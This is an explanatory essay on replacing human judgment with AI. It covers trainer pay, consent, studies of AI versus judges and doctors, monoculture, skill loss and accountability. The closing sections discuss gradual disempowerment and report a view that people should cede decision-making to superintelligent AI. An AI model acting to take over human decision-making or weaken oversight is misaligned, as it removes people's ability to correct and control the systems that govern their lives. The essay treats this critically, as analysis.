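AI developers also buy judgment from people who agree to sell it. Doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals write tasks and grade AI models' answers for hourly pay, often through platforms such as Mercor. According to Token Runner, the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported in October 2026 that typical trainers earn between $20 and $200 an hour. Token Runner also lists rates for particular kinds of work:

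| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Rating for Google through a contractor | $18–22 |
| Rating for Google, hired directly | $28–32 |
| Machine learning experts on Mercor | $70–120 |
| Finance experts on Mercor | $60–180 |

The Google figures come from a 2025 WIRED report and the others from Mercor's listings. Hourly rates can overstate earnings because some working time may be unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, $20 per paid hour comes to about $13 per hour worked. Banking experts in 2026 may do better, but the CWA, an American communications workers' union, argues that the AI industry is driving a race to the bottom for workers in both rich and developing countries.

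The work can also end suddenly. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 people who had been training its models. Its email to them said that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions" and that xAI would hire specialist tutors faster. One would expect this if models had learned most of what an ordinary rater could teach them. Specialists may later lose their work too, since a company pays once for a lawyer's grading but can use the resulting model for as long as it likes.

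On *60 Minutes*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that AI was changing human work and that "evolution is natural". The economist Daron Acemoglu replied that these platforms employ few people compared with the number AI will replace, because "that's the whole point of automation".

Mercor says it pays out more than $2 million a day. If the average rate is $100 an hour, that pays for 20,000 hours a day, or full-time work for 2,500 people. Meta cut about three times as many jobs in a single round of layoffs. Mercor is only one platform, many of its experts work part-time, and nobody yet knows how many jobs the models they train will replace. Still, the scale makes Acemoglu's side of the argument more plausible. A great many platforms like Mercor would be needed to employ a large share of the world's lawyers, accountants and support agents, and the industry has little reason to grow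 that large because experts have to teach a model each skill only once.

### Paying for recorded judgment

The law professor De Stefano, in *Training Your Replacement One Keystroke at a Time*, calls the training of AI through ordinary work a hidden form of wage theft. Workers have long had to train their replacements when companies outsource jobs, but they usually knew they were doing it. Recording software lets an employer collect the same knowledge without giving workers time or pay for teaching it.

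Employers often own the documents and code their employees produce at work, and might argue that they own everything else produced there too. But it is less obvious that someone who agreed to answer customers' questions also agreed to teach a machine how to answer them.

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra et al., 2018) proposes paying people for the data they generate, with unions to bargain for them. Bargaining together matters because one person's data are worth almost nothing on their own. Suppose a support tool is worth $10 million a year and 5,000 agents supplied the conversations used to train it. An equal share would be $2,000 each. But if the company would lose only $5 by removing any one agent's conversations, it has no reason to offer that agent more than $5. At that rate, it would pay all the agents a total of $25,000 for data that are together worth $10 million.

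Payment also requires knowing who contributed what, which can conflict with privacy. Meta told employees that it would separate the recorded data from their identities, so nobody could look up or delete one person's records. For the same reason, nobody could work out what Meta owed that person. A company could avoid this conflict by paying everyone it records the same amount, but the best performers would get no more than anyone else.

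### Consent and ownership

Consent would at least let workers refuse. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that European law could already protect them through purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not collect personal data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Sardeli argues that employees write chat messages to do their jobs, so feeding them to an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Meta told Ireland's privacy regulator that neither European employees' data nor screen content was part of the tool's primary purpose. By that account, Meta captured the messages incidentally. Whether this matters legally is one of the points in dispute.

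An employee who fears being laid off next may not feel free to refuse consent, which is why European regulators have long doubted that employees can consent freely. A company that does get real consent will have data only from volunteers, who may work differently from their colleagues.

One person's consent can also hurt others. Suppose an AI company needs ten of 100 lawyers to teach a model a kind of contract work, and the model will then cost all 100 lawyers $10,000 each in lost fees. The company offers each teacher $15,000. Each lawyer who gets the offer has reason to accept, because if they refuse, the company will find someone else and they will lose the $10,000 anyway. The company pays $150,000, and the lawyers lose $1 million in fees. Their clients may gain more than that from cheaper contracts, so this isn't necessarily a reason to forbid the sale. But the 90 lawyers who bear most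 of the loss had no part in the agreement.

Workers could go further and claim ownership of the record, which would let them sell it or take it to their next employer. But a work record usually involves other people. In some sense, a support conversation also belongs to the customer, and an email also belongs to its sender. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, after removing anything confidential. The contractors may have made those files, but their former employers probably own many of them and had no say in the sale.

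Hollywood actors have had some success combining consent and pay. Their union's 2023 agreement with the studios generally requires a studio to get a performer's consent, and often to pay them, before using a digital replica of them. This is easier to enforce for actors than for support agents, because a replica is recognizably one person, while nobody can recognize a particular agent in a support tool that blends the habits of thousands.

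Negotiating as a group before the recording starts therefore seems more practical for most workers. The agreement could limit how the company uses the data, set a payment for everyone recorded and require severance pay if the resulting system eliminates their jobs. A company might accept this to get careful examples, particularly from the few people who handle its unusual cases. The agreement would not protect workers at other companies that later buy the system, who could lose their jobs to it without having been recorded.

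## What changes when learned judgment replaces human judgment

When a machine takes over employees' decisions, it also affects the people those decisions are about. A borrower, patient or defendant may get a faster and more consistent answer, but the machine may miss something a person would have noticed. That is a loss if the missed detail is an important fact about the case, but not if it is the color of the applicant's skin.

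### Information that never reached the records

A program can't use what nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* proposes a test of how much this matters. Researchers gather cases that the program can't distinguish, then check whether the expert can.

Suppose 100 payments look identical in a bank's records, and 20 of them are fraudulent. A program that sees only those records has to treat them all the same way. If a false alarm costs $20 and a missed fraud costs $180, the program does best to refuse them all, at a cost of 80 × $20 = $1,600. An analyst who phones the customers refuses only 25 payments, 15 of them fraudulent. The analyst's errors cost 10 × $20 + 5 × $180 = $1,100, which saves the bank $500 by using information that isn't in the records.

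The researchers applied their test to 3,617 emergency room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score, based on nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, was also available. Groups of patients with identical facts were too small for a precise comparison, since 2,893 patients formed 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. The researchers therefore formed seven larger groups in which no flowchart of up to three questions could help much to predict who would need treatment. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions still correlated somewhat with the patients' outcomes.

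This extra information made little difference on average. Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions reduced the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it. A policy that consulted doctors about one of the seven groups would have automated 86% of the decisions. It would have admitted 54% of the patients who didn't need a bed, compared with 77% under the doctors. But it would have admitted only 97.4% of those who did need one, below the minimum of 99% in medical guidelines.

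A hospital could therefore need its doctors' judgment for some patients and not for others. It could also record more of what doctors see, and a more complex program might find patterns that a short flowchart misses. However, the test measures only knowledge that helps predict the outcome. A doctor who admits a stable patient because nobody is at home to look after them would seem to add nothing. This is the problem of omitted payoffs, which also complicates the bail study.

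### Values that people work out as they decide

Recording more facts doesn't help if people don't know what they value until they face a case. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a donated kidney (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). The participants said which facts about a patient should matter, then chose between two patients at a time and explained their choices.

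Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about what mattered while they were reasoning. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should be irrelevant, then started using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some said more information might change their decisions. Half used thresholds or similar rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. For example, one participant gave priority to patients with children but refused to give more priority for two children than for one, because losing a parent is terrible either way.

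A model trained on people's first answers would miss their later changes of mind. It could learn from their considered answers instead, but then someone has to decide when they have considered enough. Keswani and colleagues interviewed lay people about imaginary patients, so the study doesn't show how often transplant doctors change their minds. The US already allocates kidneys under national policies, and the people who write those policies can argue about values beforehand, but only for the kinds of cases they think of.

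MacLeod (2025), in *The Economics of Professional Decision-Making*, gives a more formal reason why professionals need values as well as predictions. MacLeod uses Truman Bewley's theory of Knightian uncertainty, in which people can't assign one exact probability to an outcome. Suppose an analyst can say only that a payment has between a 5% and a 15% chance of being fraudulent. With costs of $20 and $180, approving is better at 5% and refusing is better at 15%, so comparing average costs doesn't determine the decision. The analyst needs another principle, such as giving customers the benefit of the doubt. If a program simply reported a 9% chance of fraud and approved the payment, nobody would notice that there had been a choice to make. MacLeod concludes that AI tools can help professionals under some conditions, but in other cases need to include human values explicitly.

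### Mercy or bias

People who decide case by case can also be kinder than the rules require. *Judge AI* repeats an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran with 31 US federal judges. The judges heard an appeal in a war crimes case adapted from a real one in the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supported forces that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether convicting him required proof that he had specifically directed his support toward the crimes.

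Some judges received a precedent for upholding the conviction, and others received one for reversing it. Some read about a defendant who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and others read about one who ridiculed the court and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students, and *Judge AI* gave each of its four versions to GPT-4o 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

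| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o and the students followed the precedent more than the judges did, and the defendant's character had little effect on their decisions. The judges were much more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant, at least when the precedent was against him, but none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

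The judges' percentages come from very small groups, and some of their decisions may have been slips. They reversed the conviction only eight times in total, and in three of those cases their written reasons argued for upholding it. At least one of those three reversals must be included in the 40% in the first row.

Telling GPT-4o that real judges take sympathy into account did not make it more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant. When asked to decide as a legal realist, meaning someone who thinks that judges look beyond formal rules, it still upheld his conviction and gave moral arguments for doing so. Among newer models, Llama 4 Scout was more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him in one of two settings. The paper suggests that GPT-4o may have missed subtle details because it worked partly from summaries. But the paper also reports that GPT-4o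 received the documents with details about the defendant's character in full, which makes this explanation doubtful.

The results could mean that GPT-4o was a better judge than the human judges. A defendant's later remorse does not change what he did during the war, although a judge could argue that it is evidence of his intentions at the time. The researchers favor the view that the human judges were better, because experienced judges know when a rule would lead to a bad result. They argue that if GPT-4o was better than the judges, the students must have been better too, which hardly anyone would accept. This argument is not conclusive, because students could be better at ignoring a defendant's character and worse at most other parts of judging.

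A second experiment suggests that judges sometimes object to the law itself. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had tested on 61 federal judges. A woman had suffered $750,000 in pain and other non-economic harm in a car accident. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which capped such damages, and the judges had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

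Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the more sympathetic party. But only 31% of the judges applied the cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran think the judges may have considered the cap unjust regardless of the victim. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps, so the view is not unusual. A legislator who voted for the cap might still object to judges avoiding it. In some versions of the case, the law was a flexible standard, so a few of the apparent errors may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

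*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three AI models with lay people and legal professionals in experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against justice. Models instructed to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models instructed to be just disregarded the rules. Whoever writes the instructions therefore settles a conflict that human judges can weigh again in every case.

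A firm can write some mercy into its rules. If a bank's clerks sometimes waive late fees for customers who have just lost their jobs, the bank can make job loss a criterion for the waiver. Everyone who qualifies will get it, including people the clerks would have disliked. But the bank can't write a criterion for a hardship nobody has thought of.

### The gains from consistency and openness

Discretion can produce very unequal treatment. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had an 88% chance of success with one immigration judge and a 5% chance with another. The cases are unlikely to have differed that much. Katz and Zamir found that AI models' decisions varied far less than people's did. Removing inconsistency can also improve accuracy, as the studies of clinicians showed. But it doesn't guarantee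 good decisions, because a program that copied the stricter Miami judge would consistently reject nearly all Colombian applicants.

Programs can reduce prejudice too, though they can also learn it. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found a similar bias in language models that matched résumés to jobs. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of tests.

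Bias is easier to detect and correct in a program than in people. An employer can change the names on thousands of applications and see whether the program's scores change, but its recruiters would notice if it tried the same test on them. When researchers found that health software underestimated Black patients' needs, they could reduce the bias by changing what the software predicted, whereas nobody can retrain thousands of doctors that way.

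Written criteria also give people something to dispute. The lawyers in the war crimes case could not have challenged the judges' sympathy, because none of the judges wrote about it. But a customer who learns that the bank values a false alarm at $20 can argue that it should be $60. Payoff tables and rubrics have this advantage much more than neural networks trained on past decisions, whose criteria are not written down.

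Faster decisions can matter as much to the people waiting for them as to the firm that makes them. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, mentions an AI arbitration platform from the American Arbitration Association and says such systems could make rulings faster and much cheaper. Without an AI arbitrator, someone with a $2,000 claim who can't afford a lawyer may not get a ruling.

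### Values that go out of date

A model trained on past decisions keeps applying the values in those decisions until someone retrains it. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A model trained on their diagnoses from the 1960s would have kept making that diagnosis after psychiatrists stopped.

Amazon had a related problem with an experimental program for rating job applicants. The company trained the program on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and that Amazon had abandoned the project.

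People can also be slow to change their values, and a judge with a lifetime appointment may never do so. Once an organization knows what it wants, it can retrain a program and change all its decisions at once. Noticing that values have changed is harder. When people decide cases, a new attitude often appears first as an exception. One clerk waives a fee or one court refuses to apply a cap, and others imitate the exception or object to it. A program that decides every case makes no such exceptions, and it leaves the organization without new human decisions for retraining.

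A bank could deliberately keep having employees make a few of the decisions. Suppose it sends them 200 randomly chosen fee complaints a month, and they decide without seeing the program's answer. If they used to waive 30% of fees and now waive 40%, the bank will probably notice within a month, because chance alone would rarely change the figure by more than about 7 percentage points. The bank would then have to decide whether its employees' judgment had improved or they had just become more lenient.

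### One standard for many firms

Many firms using the same program share its mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that this can make firms' decisions worse overall, even if the program is more accurate than the people it replaces and no firm wants to give it up.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A program that both firms can buy ranks that applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The firms choose in random order.

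If both firms rely on their recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires the outstanding applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's recruiter prefers that applicant to the other remaining one 70% of the time. So one of the firms hires the outstanding applicant in 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of cases. If both use the program, they hire its top two choices, which include the outstanding applicant 85% of the time. The result is worse even though the program is more accurate, because the second firm no longer provides an independent opinion.

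Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter, though. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the program | 50.5% | 42.5% |

When firms all use the same model, applicants can lose more than the firms do. If ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of reliable borrowers, and their mistakes are independent, nearly every reliable borrower can get a loan from at least one of them. If all ten use one model with the same error rate, they reject the same 10% of reliable borrowers, who then can't get a loan from any of them.

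Using different models only partly solves the problem because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as panels of AI evaluators show. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

On questions of value, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compares models' clinical decisions with those of a volunteer sample of US physicians. Each model answered each case ten times. The models often gave the same answer all ten times, even in cases where the physicians disagreed strongly. A patient who asks such a model again for a second opinion is therefore likely to get the same answer.

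Models can differ greatly in their values. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. A firm that chooses a model for its low price may therefore also be choosing how often it will be advised to break its contracts.

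Uniformity is often desirable. Hospitals shouldn't disagree about the right dose of a drug, and courts try to treat similar cases alike. If somebody finds a shared mistake, developers can also correct it everywhere at once. Independent judgments are most useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, but firms that all want the most accurate program have little incentive to preserve them.

### Skills that fade

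Organizations need people who can notice when a program is wrong and take over from it, but people may lose these skills if they rarely use them. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

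The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so the drop is worrying. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. The results hint at this, because even when doctors used AI after its introduction, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the original 28.4%. Randomized trials have generally found that AI increases detection, so lost skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

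People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test afterward, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

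Both studies concern technical skills, and finding a polyp is prediction in the economists' sense. We know less about whether people become worse at judging what matters. Such a decline would be harder to detect, because there is no equivalent of counting missed polyps.

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Few people mind being slower at long division than their grandparents were. Some AI tools also teach their users. When one such tool failed, the customer support agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. A hospital that needs to preserve a skill can have doctors do some examinations without AI, but the patients they examine that way may get worse care, so the hospital has to decide how much practice is worth the risk to them.

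### Who answers for the decision

A program trained on many people's decisions can apply a standard that none of them chose. If a bank's analysts are split between cutoffs of 10% and 30%, a program that averages them will use 20%, and no analyst can explain to a customer who complains why 20% is right.

It may still be clear who has to pay for a program's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Liability gives firms a reason to check what their programs do, and it also applies to decisions that nobody watches. A manager with limited attention may be right to leave small disputes to a program, but can still be responsible for that choice.

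Compensating people doesn't explain why they lost, though. In a lecture in April 2026, Eric Posner of the University of Chicago said that AI systems give plausible legal reasons that may not be what determined their decisions. The same was probably true of the judges who responded to sympathy without mentioning it, but people can question a judge, appeal or campaign for a different one. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner would want a human to flip the coin in a case that could go either way, "so we can argue about it".

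Handing over responsibility can be a relief for the person who decides. One participant in the kidney study liked the idea of following a computer's answer because they wouldn't have to feel guilty. This would benefit someone who has to make such choices every week. But if guilt also makes people check their reasons, removing it could leave patients worse off.

In other cases, somebody did choose the values, and the problem is whose interests they serve. In *Book review*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) praises Joshua Gans's textbook *Microeconomics of AI* for its attention to judgment but thinks it should say more about conflicts between people over what AI systems maximize. Social media companies, for example, typically design their algorithms to increase engagement and advertising revenue, while the public may be more concerned about democracy and mental health, a conflict that better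 judgment by the engineers would not resolve.

The same question applies to the bank's $20, which leaves out the harm to a traveler who can't pay for a hotel room because of a false alarm. Customers would need some power over the bank to get such harm included, for example through regulation, a right to compensation or the ability to switch banks.

### Institutions that need people

People have some of their power over institutions because institutions depend on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to participate. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. It also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey orders.

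If AI systems can do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to consider what people want. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each replacement makes sense to the firm or government that makes it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the effects to reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence the laws on automation.

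Codifying judgment removes the discretion that lets employees soften a rule when they apply it. If a government adopts a cruel rule for welfare claims, some of the thousands of people who handle the claims will look for exceptions, complain or resign. A program will apply the rule to everyone. Removing discretion also makes it harder for corrupt or prejudiced officials to undermine a good law, so whether it is a loss depends on who controls the rules.

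Countries with large oil revenues are a natural comparison, since their governments depend less on taxpayers. Many political scientists have argued that oil makes governments less democratic, but the evidence is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that oil generally led to dictatorship. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. This suggests that people can keep control of a government that doesn't need their work, at least if strong institutions already exist. The comparison is limited, though, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

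Critics of the disempowerment argument reply that people could still vote, own the companies that use AI and have AI advisers of their own. Loyal and competent advisers would warn people who were about to give up too much control. This is a good reply for people who own a lot of shares, but most people live mainly on their wages, so they would depend on governments continuing to respect their votes. Competition could also make warnings hard to act on, because a firm or country that kept slower human decision makers might lose to one that didn't.

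In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about this in public. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expected people to cede decision-making power to superintelligent AI and thought that in many cases people should. The article also cited earlier comments by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta said that humans should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

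According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it complete a task, like driving a car, is different from letting it govern society. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but less clear for a program that decides who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Each of these decisions is a task, but an institution that automates all of them has also handed over much of its power over people's lives. Whether people still govern then depends on whether they can find out and change the values the programs apply.
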